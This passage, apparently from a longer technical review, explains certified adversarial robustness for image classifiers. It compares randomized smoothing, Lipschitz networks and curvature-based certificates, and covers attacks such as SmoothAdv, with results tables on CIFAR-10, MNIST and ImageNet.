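On CIFAR-10, STN has higher accuracy than the cascade, both certified and on clean images. On MNIST, the cascade has higher certified accuracy, but STN is far more accurate on clean images. Wong and colleagues' guarantees are also deterministic, while STN's have a small chance of being wrong.

STN's reported certified accuracy on MNIST is 51% at a radius of 1.4 but 69.0% at 1.58. A single classifier's certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so the two results can both be right only if they come from different noise levels or differently trained networks.

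The CIFAR-10 result has better support, because Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern with their own radius. When they used the same small network architecture as Wong and colleagues, smoothing certified more images than Wong and colleagues' method at all but the smallest radii, and a larger base network increased the lead. They attribute smoothing's advantage to Wong and colleagues' training, which constrains the network so strongly that many of its weights become zero, whereas smoothing leaves the base network unconstrained.

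The certified perturbations on CIFAR-10 are small, however. An ℓ2 radius of 0.14 guarantees protection only against changes of up to about 0.65/255 per coordinate, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level colour scale and about a twelfth of the standard ℓ∞ budget.

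## Does a certified bound change when the attack is second-order?

A certified bound does not change when the attack is second-order. A valid certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, whether the attacker finds it with gradients, with curvature or by chance. A stronger attack can lower a model's empirical robust accuracy, but never below the certified accuracy of the same model under the same norm and budget.

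Li and colleagues came close to testing this directly. In the final version of their certification paper, they attacked STN, their noise-based defence, using the averaged gradients that their 2018 paper presented as second-order. For ℓ2, they used these gradients in the Carlini-Wagner attack. STN was slightly less accurate than TRADES under small perturbations and more accurate under large ones. Its measured accuracy stayed noticeably above the certified bound. A result clearly below the bound would have indicated a mistake in the proof, the code or the sampling.

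### Where a certified model can still fail

A certificate guarantees nothing beyond its radius. If an image has a certified radius of 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.6 may or may not change the label. The guarantee also depends on the norm, which matters most for dense perturbations.

With randomized smoothing, the certificate covers only the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, so an application that leaves out the noise to save time has no guarantee. A perturbation that fools the base network when no noise is added may still leave the vote unchanged.

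Sampling can also produce a false certificate. Cohen and colleagues allow a 0.1% error rate, so they should expect at most about ten false certificates among 10,000 test images. That rate applies to each certification run, so if an attacker could have one vulnerable image certified 1,000 times with fresh noise, the chance of at least one false certificate could reach 63%.

Finally, the program that computes the certificate may contain errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) addresses this with a certifier that is formally proven correct. The best CIFAR-10 result the paper cites, 78.1% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141, comes from an unverified program. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the verified certifier came within 0.3 points of the best unverified result, 95.7%.

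### Dense perturbations and ℓ2 certificates

An ℓ∞ attack that changes all d coordinates by ε, with or without curvature, produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of ε√d. For the usual CIFAR-10 budget this is

(8/255) · √3072 ≈ 1.74

An ℓ2 certificate must therefore reach 1.74 to cover every perturbation in that budget. (Changing one pixel from black to white in all three colours has nearly the same length, √3 or about 1.73, so the same certificate would cover that sparse attack too.)

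In d dimensions, an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. Unless the noise is very strong, Gaussian smoothing can certify an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 only if the classifier gives almost all noisy copies of the input the same label. The table uses the tight radius, σΦ⁻¹(p₁).

| Noise level σ | Share of noisy copies that must get the top label |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | More than 100,000 samples can establish |
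| 0.5 | 99.975% |
| 1 | 95.9% |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 1 hides most of the detail in a small photograph.

### Why changing the noise does not help much

Laplace noise suits ℓ1 perturbations, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. For ℓ∞, two papers from 2020 show that no kind of noise can do much better than Gaussian noise.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider a base classifier that adds up all the coordinates and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker who raises every coordinate by ε raises the total by εd. Independent noise typically changes the total by only σ√d, because positive and negative values partly cancel. Relative to the noise, the attack has a strength of

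εd / (σ√d) = ε√d / σ

which grows with the number of coordinates. The shape of the noise hardly matters, since the sum of many independent values is close to Gaussian anyway. Kumar and colleagues prove that for a broad class of independent noise, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the same rate as for Gaussian noise.

Some alternatives to Gaussian noise certify much smaller radii. For uniform noise between −b and b, they show that the certified ℓ∞ radius is always below 2b/d. With b = 1 on CIFAR-10, that is less than 0.17/255. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation certifies a radius of about 6.2/255 if 99% of the noisy copies agree.

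*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that the noise is independent across pixels. If a permitted perturbation shifts the noise so far that the old and new distributions barely overlap, some classifier can assign them different labels. The noise must therefore be wide in the direction of every permitted perturbation. Blum and colleagues find at least d/2 perpendicular directions in which an ℓ∞ perturbation can reach the full length ε√d. From this they prove that the noise variance must grow in proportion to d for 99% of the pixels. Certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing by √d is therefore close to the best that smoothing can do for ℓ∞.

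These proofs cover certificates that must hold for every possible base classifier. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) finds the same limit for any method that uses only the probability of the correct class, and suggests collecting more information about the base classifier.

Such theorems limit the noise and not the accuracy, so they don't rule out smoothing for high-dimensional images, although *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) comments that they make it look "doomed" for high-dimensional problems. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, a certificate of that length needs a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range of pixel values. But averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels leaves a 32 by 32 image with noise of about 0.46, the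 same minimum that a CIFAR-10 image needs. A larger image is therefore no harder to certify than a small one if the classifier can recognise its content at low resolution, but the classifier cannot use the finer detail.

### An attack on the smoothed classifier

To attack a smoothed classifier properly, an attacker has to target the vote. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, approximate the vote by the base network's average probability for the correct class. Let F_y be that probability for a single input and η the Gaussian noise. Their attack, SmoothAdv, solves

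maximise −log E[F_y(x + δ + η)] subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

Averaging the gradients of the base network's loss, as Li and colleagues do, pursues a different objective when that loss is the cross-entropy:

maximise E[−log F_y(x + δ + η)] subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

The formulas differ only in whether the average is taken before or after the logarithm, but they lead to different perturbations. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the first of two noisy copies and 0.001 on the second. The attacker can lower either probability.

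| Change | Average probability | Rise in SmoothAdv's objective | Rise in the averaged loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy, 0.9 to 0.4 | 0.45 to 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Second copy, 0.001 to 0.00001 | 0.45 to 0.45 | 0.001 | 2.30 |

The second change does not affect the vote because the network already misclassifies that copy, yet an attacker who maximises the averaged loss would prefer it. An attacker using SmoothAdv would prefer the first change, which could take a vote from the correct class. SmoothAdv's gradient is also an average of the base network's loss gradients, but it weights each copy by the probability of the correct class, so copies that are already misclassified hardly count. According to Salman and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues had tried the averaged loss against their own smoothed classifiers and found it ineffective.

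SmoothAdv optimizes its objective with PGD or a similar first-order method, estimating the gradient from m noisy copies of the input. With one copy, the two objectives are identical, and the attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network. The attack grew stronger as m increased, up to about 128 copies, and brought the empirical accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models closer to their certified accuracy.

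Salman and colleagues also describe a version of the attack that needs no gradients. It multiplies each noise vector by the network's output on the input with that noise added, then averages the results. This gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average probability, but the attack was weak in practice, probably because the estimate varies too much between samples.

### Using the attack to enlarge certificates

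An attack cannot weaken a valid certificate, but training on it can produce a model with larger ones. For each training image, Salman and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw between one and eight noise vectors.
2. Run a few steps of SmoothAdv with these vectors to find an adversarial example for the smoothed classifier.
3. Add the same noise vectors to the adversarial example.
4. Update the base network to classify these noisy copies correctly.

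They then certify the trained model with Cohen and colleagues' procedure, without changing the formula. The radii grow because the base network labels noisy copies more consistently. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra training data.

| ℓ2 radius | Training on noise only (Cohen and colleagues) | Training on SmoothAdv examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
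| 1 | 22% | 38% |
| 1.75 | 10% | 24% |
| 2.25 | 4% | 16% |

A radius of 1.75 is just enough to cover the dense perturbations described above, so the 24% also holds for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 37% to 45%.

Each figure comes from the best model for that radius, and Salman and colleagues chose from a grid of 640 combinations of settings. The larger search may explain a little of the improvement, but not most of it, because their models also did better at each noise level separately. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, so the attack used in training has to target the smoothed classifier.

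Their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than the empirical accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' models under SmoothAdv. Apart from the small chance of sampling error, no future attack within the same budget can reverse that ranking, though one could reverse a ranking based on two empirical figures.

### The gap for ℓ∞ in 2026

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report AutoAttack and certified accuracy for the same models. Their method, AD-CERT, starts with a teacher, a network that has gone through ordinary adversarial training. A student network with the same architecture then learns from a weighted sum of two losses:

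- The first compares the student's probabilities on an adversarial example with the teacher's on the clean image.
- The second uses interval bound propagation (IBP). Each pixel becomes an interval from x − ε to x + ε, and the method computes the range of values that each layer can produce. The loss penalises the student if the resulting ranges allow a wrong class to win.

After training, a separate verifier tries to prove that the model's prediction is robust on each image. Its certificates are deterministic, so they have no sampling error. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

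| Model and ℓ∞ budget | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At 8/255, a new attack of any order could lower the AD-CERT student's accuracy to at most 0.85 points below its AutoAttack figure. The teacher is more accurate under AutoAttack, but its 42% is not certified, and the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. The student's small gap between AutoAttack and certified accuracy comes with a loss of nearly 20 points in clean accuracy at this budget.

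The training method strongly affects how much of a model's robustness a verifier can prove. With the same teacher and verifier at 2/255, another distillation method, CC-DIST, reached 69.97% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 59.80% certified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses adversarial accuracy as an upper bound on the accuracy that even an exact verifier could certify.

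At 8/255, Melis and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 40.39% for SortNet, which is higher than AD-CERT's. SortNet is a Lipschitz-based method, meaning that its architecture limits how much its output can change when the input changes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls such methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at that budget. SortNet comes within two points of the teacher's AutoAttack accuracy, but the teacher has only seven layers, and larger adversarially trained networks score higher.

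Despite the theoretical limits, smoothing is competitive at small ℓ∞ budgets. In 2019 Salman and colleagues reached 68.2% certified accuracy at 2/255, with 86.2% clean accuracy, by dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d to get an ℓ∞ radius. Both figures are higher than AD-CERT's. The comparison favours smoothing somewhat, because its certificates are only probabilistic and Salman and colleagues chose the model from all those they had trained, including ones with extra data. At 8/255, smoothing's certified accuracy is 24%, well below AD-CERT's 35.84%.

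### The gap for ℓ2

Lipschitz-based networks also lead recent work on deterministic ℓ2 certificates. A function has a Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. For a two-class network whose score f(x) is positive for one class and negative for the other, the certified radius is |f(x)|/K. If f(x) = 0.6 and K = 1, no perturbation shorter than 0.6 can change the sign. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that computing such a certificate takes only one forward pass, while smoothing has to run the network on thousands of noisy copies of the input.

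Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K for the whole network, but usually one that is far too large. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) keep K tight by building the network mainly from operations that preserve length, such as orthogonal matrices and image shifts. Their best CIFAR-10 model, trained with extra synthetic images, reaches 92.7% clean accuracy.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Largest possible gap to true robust accuracy |
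|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7% | 11.0 points |
| 72/255 (0.28) | 68.6% | 24.1 points |
| 108/255 (0.42) | 55.8% | 36.9 points |

The last column subtracts certified accuracy from clean accuracy. This is the largest possible gap between robust and certified accuracy, since robust accuracy cannot be higher than clean accuracy. The results table does not include accuracy under attack, so the actual gap could be much smaller. Even the largest of these radii guarantees protection only against ℓ∞ changes of up to about 1.95/255.

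Hu and colleagues reach 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 with a network of two billion parameters, up to eight points more than earlier Lipschitz-based models. Salman and colleagues' smoothed classifier had reached 45% at that radius in 2019, on a sample of 500 test images. Deterministic methods therefore still have much lower certified accuracy than smoothing on large images.

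### Loose bounds or undiscovered attacks

Li and colleagues found a gap between STN's certified and empirical accuracy. They suggested that their bound might be loose or that stronger attacks might exist that nobody had yet developed, and there is evidence for both explanations.

Their bound was loose, since Cohen and colleagues obtained a larger radius from the same class frequencies. More information about the network can enlarge even that radius. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) give an extreme example in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*. Suppose a two-class network gives the top class a score of 0.55 on every noisy copy. A certificate based only on the average score must allow for a network that gives 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest, and a perturbation of length 0.13σ could lower that network's average to one half. A certificate that uses the whole distribution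 of scores can rule out such a network and has an infinite radius. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the distribution significantly enlarged the certified radius within which the network's confidence stays above a chosen level.

Their attack was probably too weak as well. It averaged gradients of the base network's loss, and Salman and colleagues later showed that SmoothAdv, an attack aimed at the smoothed classifier, works better. They tested it on Cohen and colleagues' models and not on STN, so the size of the effect on STN is unknown.

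Sampling is a third cause of the gap, which Li and colleagues do not mention in this discussion. They call 100 noisy copies per image sufficient, but with that many, their formula cannot certify a radius above about 0.6 at the noise level they used to attack the CIFAR-10 model. Beyond that radius, certified accuracy is zero however robust the model is, and neither a tighter formula for the ideal probabilities nor a stronger attack would fully close the gap.

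## Can curvature information give larger certified bounds?

Curvature information can enlarge certified bounds, but the large gains so far come from small, fully connected networks trained to have little curvature. In randomized smoothing, using the gradient in addition to the class frequencies adds little to the ℓ2 radius on real images but can add much more to the ℓ1 radius.

### From a curvature bound to a certificate

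Let f be the margin between the correct class and one wrong class, so the decision boundary between them is where f = 0. Suppose the margin at an image is f₀ and its gradient there is g. If no eigenvalue of the Hessian of f is below −K at any input, a perturbation of length r leaves a margin of at least

f₀ − ‖g‖r − ½Kr²

Setting this to zero gives a certified radius:

r = (√(‖g‖² + 2Kf₀) − ‖g‖) / K

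Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' formula for the shortest successful perturbation has the same form, but it uses only the curvature at the image. Here K bounds the curvature everywhere, so the radius is proven.

The radius depends on the margin and gradient only at the image itself. Singla and Feizi also use the network's margin at other points. They start from the exact problem, called the primal, of finding the nearest point x′ on the boundary:

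minimise ½‖x′ − x‖² subject to f(x′) = 0

The primal is hard to solve because f can have many hills and valleys. The dual problem removes the constraint and adds the margin to the objective with a weight η:

d(η) = minimum over x′ of ½‖x′ − x‖² + ηf(x′)

At any point on the boundary the second term is zero, so d(η) is never more than half the squared distance to the boundary. Every η therefore gives a valid lower bound, and the defender looks for the largest one. The curvature bound makes d(η) practical to compute. If the eigenvalues of H lie between −K and K and η is between 0 and 1/K, the objective's Hessian, I + ηH, has no negative eigenvalues. The objective is then convex, so gradient steps lead to its global minimum.

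The certificate is exact if the minimiser for the best η lies on the boundary. The lower bound then equals half the squared distance from the input to the minimiser, so the minimiser is the nearest adversarial example for that wrong class.

For example, suppose the margin falls as 1 − t when the image moves a distance t, so the boundary is at distance 1. The objective ½t² + η(1 − t) has its minimum at t = η. With K = 0.5, η can go up to 2, so the search reaches η = 1 and finds the boundary. With K = 4, η cannot exceed 0.25, so the minimiser gets no further than 0.25. The margin is linear in both cases, so the failure is due only to the loose value of K.

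Singla and Feizi define their certificate as the distance to the minimiser. In the second case this distance is 0.25, which is a valid radius but smaller than their theorem allows. The dual value is 0.219, which implies a distance of at least √(2 × 0.219), or 0.66. Even the simple formula above gives 0.5. Their certified radii could therefore be larger for images where the exactness condition fails.

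### The paired attack problem

The same method can find an attack. The attacker wants the smallest margin within a distance ρ of the image, and the dual objective is

f(x′) + (η/2)(‖x′ − x‖² − ρ²)

If η is at least K, the added quadratic offsets any downward curvature of f, so the objective is again convex. If the minimiser for the best η lies at distance exactly ρ, that minimiser is the worst perturbation in the whole ball for that wrong class. The number η plays the same role as μ in the trust-region test, but the result holds for the network itself because K bounds the curvature everywhere.

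At such a minimiser, the gradient of the margin points straight back towards the image and has length ηρ, which is at least Kρ. If PGD on the margin ends at a point on the edge of the ball that meets these two conditions, it has found the worst case, and a second-order attack cannot improve on it. The conditions hold when the gradient is large relative to the curvature, which is also when an attacker gains least from using curvature.

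Singla and Feizi measured how often each problem had a provably exact solution on MNIST. They used an attack radius of 0.5 and fully connected networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer and the sigmoid activation, a smooth S-shaped function.

| Layers | Curvature penalty in training | Clean accuracy | Worst perturbation found | Nearest adversarial example found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 98.77% | 5.05% | 2.24% |
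| 2 | Yes | 98.30% | 100% | 44.17% |
| 3 | No | 98.52% | 0% | 0.12% |
| 3 | Yes | 97.60% | 100% | 22.59% |
| 4 | No | 98.22% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 4 | Yes | 95.24% | 100% | 19.53% |

The penalty adds a multiple of the curvature bound to the training loss. The full method, curvature-based robust training (CRT), also trains the network on the perturbations that the attack problem produces.

### How the curvature bounds loosen with depth

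For a network with two layers of weights, the Hessian of the margin is

H = W₁ᵀ diag(w ⊙ s″(z)) W₁

Here W₁ holds the weights of the first layer, w is the difference between the output weights of the two classes, z holds the inputs to the hidden units, and s″ is the second derivative of the activation function. The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. Only s″(z) depends on the image, and it lies between −0.096 and 0.096 for the sigmoid and between 0 and 0.25 for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Inserting the highest or lowest possible value for each hidden unit gives two fixed matrices, whose extreme eigenvalues bound the curvature at every input.

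The method needs differentiable activations because it relies on a finite K that limits how fast the margin's slope can change. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, so no such K exists. For two-layer ReLU networks, Singla and Feizi instead find a quadratic function that is never above the margin. This lower bound gave a mean certified radius of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for CROWN, a method that bounds slopes.

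In a deeper network, the Hessian is a sum with one term for each hidden layer. Each term depends on how strongly the earlier layers stretch a perturbation and how strongly the later ones pass it on. Singla and Feizi bound both effects by multiplying the sizes of the weight matrices, which assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can. Real layers rarely all do this for the same input, and the overestimate grows with each layer. The next table compares the largest curvature found at test images with the proven bound, both averaged over pairs of classes. The sigmoid networks were trained on the perturbations from the attack problem, with or without a small curvature penalty.

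| Layers | Found, no penalty | Proven, no penalty | Found, with penalty | Proven, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 72 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 3,295 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 87 | 343,582 | 1.7 | 10.2 |

Without the penalty, the proven bound on a four-layer network's curvature is almost 4,000 times the largest curvature found. A loose bound can make a robust network appear vulnerable. A two-layer network trained on PGD examples kept 96.26% accuracy under PGD at a radius of 0.5, and the method certified 93.37%. A three-layer network trained the same way kept 96.14% under PGD, but the method certified none of its predictions.

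For two-layer networks, limiting s″ to the values it can take near the image gives a tighter bound, which raised the mean certified radius of an ordinary sigmoid network from 0.50 to 0.58. Doing the same in deeper networks gave no significant improvement.

### Certified accuracy by number of layers

Singla and Feizi compared CRT with the method of Wong and colleagues and with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with linear bounds on each layer. The table shows results on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. CRT used softplus networks and the two baselines used ReLU networks of the same size.

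| Layers | CRT, clean | CRT, certified | Wong and colleagues, certified | CROWN-IBP, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68% | 69.79% | 44.29% | 44.96% |
| 3 | 97.43% | 57.78% | 44.21% | 44.74% |
| 4 | 95.60% | 53.19% | 44.66% | 43.83% |

CRT has a clear lead, and the baselines' clean accuracy is only 84% to 90%. But the lead shrinks from 25 points with two layers to less than nine with four. Deeper networks also need a stronger penalty. With the penalty that worked best for two layers, CRT certified only 6.25% of images for the four-layer network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, CRT's lead over the better baseline fell from 5.8 points with two layers to 1.5 with four.

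The comparison may also favour CRT. Its certificates cover only the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest score, so they don't rule out a change to another label. The runner-up is usually the easiest target, since the mean certified radius was larger for a random wrong class, but not necessarily for every image. Methods like Wong and colleagues' usually cover every wrong class. The comparison also leaves out their cascade, which had certified 74.6% at the same radius.

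Singla and Feizi also compared CRT with randomized smoothing at a radius of 0.5, modifying smoothing to consider only two classes, as CRT does. On two-layer sigmoid networks, CRT certified 95.61% and smoothing certified 93.75%. With three layers, the figures were 94.99% for CRT and 94.00% for smoothing. With four layers, smoothing was slightly ahead, at 93.68% against 93.41%.

The results on CIFAR-10 are much weaker, partly because fully connected networks classify photographs poorly. At a radius of 0.5, the curvature penalty raised certified accuracy from 14.10% to 26.50% for the two-layer network and from zero to 21.07% for the four-layer network. Clean accuracy stayed below 51%. Salman and colleagues' smoothed classifiers had reached 58% certified accuracy at the same 0.5 radius. The leading certified methods from 2026 described in the previous section do not use curvature.

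### Estimating curvature without proving a bound

The largest curvature found is much smaller than the proven bound, so using it for K would give a larger but unproven radius. CLEVER, a robustness score introduced by Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues in 2018, takes a similar approach. The original version computes gradients at random points around an image and fits a statistical distribution to the largest gradient lengths. It uses this distribution to estimate the steepest slope in the neighbourhood, then divides the margin by that slope to get the score. A second-order version estimates the largest curvature in the same way and puts it into a formula like the one at the start of this section.

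Estimating the curvature instead of using a proven bound can give a much larger radius. When the margin and the gradient length are both 1, an estimated curvature of 87 gives a radius of 0.14, while the proven bound of 343,582 gives 0.0024. The correct radius could be between the two or above both, but only 0.0024 is proven. Random points can miss a small region where the loss bends sharply, and an attacker can search for that region. A high CLEVER score therefore does not rule out a nearby adversarial example, and a defender should not report it as a certified radius.

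### A curvature bound from smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a proven curvature bound for a network of any depth, including ReLU networks. Let p(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that the base classifier puts in the top class. Singla and Feizi prove that every eigenvalue of the Hessian of p lies between −1/σ² and 1/σ². With p = 0.6 and a gradient of zero, the formula at the start of this section gives a radius of 0.45σ, compared with 0.25σ from p alone. With p = 0.9 it gives only 0.89σ, less than the 1.28σ from p alone, because the curvature bound is not tight.

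*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* works out the exact limit by finding the worst base classifier that has both the observed share p and the observed gradient length. Without gradient information, the worst classifier has a single flat boundary, with all the wrongly labelled copies on one side. Moving the image towards that side lowers p as fast as possible, so this classifier has the largest gradient that p allows. If the observed gradient is smaller, some of the wrongly labelled copies must lie in other directions. The worst classifier then has two parallel boundaries, with the correct class between them. An attacker who moves towards one wrong region also moves away from the other, so changing the vote takes a longer perturbation.

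At a distance r, the lowest possible share of the top class is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a + p) − r/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − r/σ)

where a is the share of noisy copies in the wrong region on the far side. The gradient determines a through

φ(Φ⁻¹(a + p)) − φ(Φ⁻¹(a)) = σ‖∇p‖

where φ is the density of a standard Gaussian. The certified radius is the r at which the lowest share falls to one half. If the gradient has its maximum length, a is zero, the far region disappears and the radius is the same as without the gradient. If the gradient is zero, the two wrong regions are equally large, which gives the largest gain:

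| Share p | Radius from p alone | Radius if the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ | 1.27σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |

Levine and colleagues put the radius in the first case slightly below 0.84σ, the ordinary radius for p = 0.8. They reason that only half of the wrongly labelled 40% lies on the side the attacker moves towards. But some copies still fall into the region on the other side, and the paper's equations give a radius of about 0.68σ.

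Most images gain less than the table shows, since their gradients are not zero. With p = 0.8 and half the maximum gradient, the radius is 1.01σ. This radius cannot be improved using only p and the gradient length, because a slab classifier with the same two values has exactly this radius. In a real network, the wrongly labelled copies may lie all around the image instead of in just two regions. The network would then be much more robust at that image, but the gradient can be zero in both cases.

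### Sampling costs and gains on real data

A defender needs an upper limit on the gradient length to use this certificate, because an underestimate could produce a false certificate. Levine and colleagues draw pairs of independent noise vectors. For each pair, they take the dot product if the classifier puts both noisy copies of the input in the top class, and zero otherwise. The average of these values, divided by σ⁴, estimates the squared gradient length using only the classifier's labels.

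The number of noisy copies required grows in proportion to the number of input coordinates. The certificate depends on σ²‖∇p‖², which cannot exceed 0.16. On CIFAR-10 with 100,000 copies, the margin of error for this quantity is about 2.7, so the estimate is useless. Levine and colleagues therefore tested the method on MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, and even there it gave no significant gains until they used ten million copies per image. The same precision on CIFAR-10 would require more than 600 million copies per image.

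Their alternative, Gaussian dipole smoothing, does not depend on the number of coordinates. For each noise vector, it classifies the image with the noise added and with the noise subtracted. If both copies get the wrong label, no single perturbation can move towards both, because they lie on opposite sides of the image. For example, when p = 0.8, the radius stays at 0.84σ if two opposite copies are never both wrong, rises to 0.90σ if their errors are independent, and reaches 1.27σ if every wrong copy has a wrong opposite.

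Dipole smoothing gave modest gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mainly for images with small certified radii. It slightly reduced the largest radii, because pairing halves the number of independent samples. When all 100,000 copies got the correct label at σ = 0.25, the radius fell from 0.953 to 0.947. More noise increased the benefit, since fewer images then have p close to 1, but it also lowered overall accuracy.

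### Larger gains in other norms

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) independently derived the same certificate in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, but they call it first-order because it uses first derivatives. Their framework can use any number of derivatives of the smoothed classifier. It certifies the perturbations that are safe for every smoothed classifier matching the measured values. Each extra measurement can rule out some of these classifiers, so the certified region can grow but not shrink.

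Mohapatra and colleagues prove that a classifier smoothed with Gaussian noise equals its Taylor series everywhere. All the derivatives at a single image would therefore determine the whole smoothed classifier, and the defender could compute exactly where the top class keeps more than half of the vote. The limits on ℓ∞ certificates proved by Blum and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues do not apply here, because the proofs assume that the defender knows only class frequencies. But nobody can estimate infinitely many derivatives from a finite sample, so in practice Mohapatra and colleagues use only the value and the gradient.

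They gain more from the gradient than its length alone provides, because they also use its direction. The certified region is no longer a ball. It extends least in the direction in which p falls fastest and further in directions at an angle to it. In the extreme case where the gradient has its maximum length, the base classifier must have a flat boundary, so a perturbation parallel to that boundary is safe at any length. The ordinary ℓ2 radius R does not grow in this case, but other radii can. If the gradient is spread evenly over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image:

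- The ℓ1 radius rises from R to about 55R, because changing a single coordinate moves the image almost parallel to the boundary.
- The ℓ2 radius for changes to one colour channel rises from R to 1.7R.
- The ℓ∞ radius stays at R/√3072, because a dense perturbation can point straight at the boundary.

Gains in practice are smaller because gradients are usually below the maximum, but the results follow a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Mohapatra and colleagues report significant improvements in ℓ1 radii and in ℓ2 radii for changes to one colour channel, and smaller improvements in general ℓ2 radii. On CIFAR-10, they also report larger ℓ∞ radii than ordinary Gaussian smoothing gives.

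Their estimator also makes the method practical for larger images. According to Levine and colleagues, the number of samples it needs grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. Going from a 7 by 7 pixel image to a CIFAR-10 image therefore takes about 8 times as many samples, compared with 63 times as many for Levine and colleagues' own estimator.
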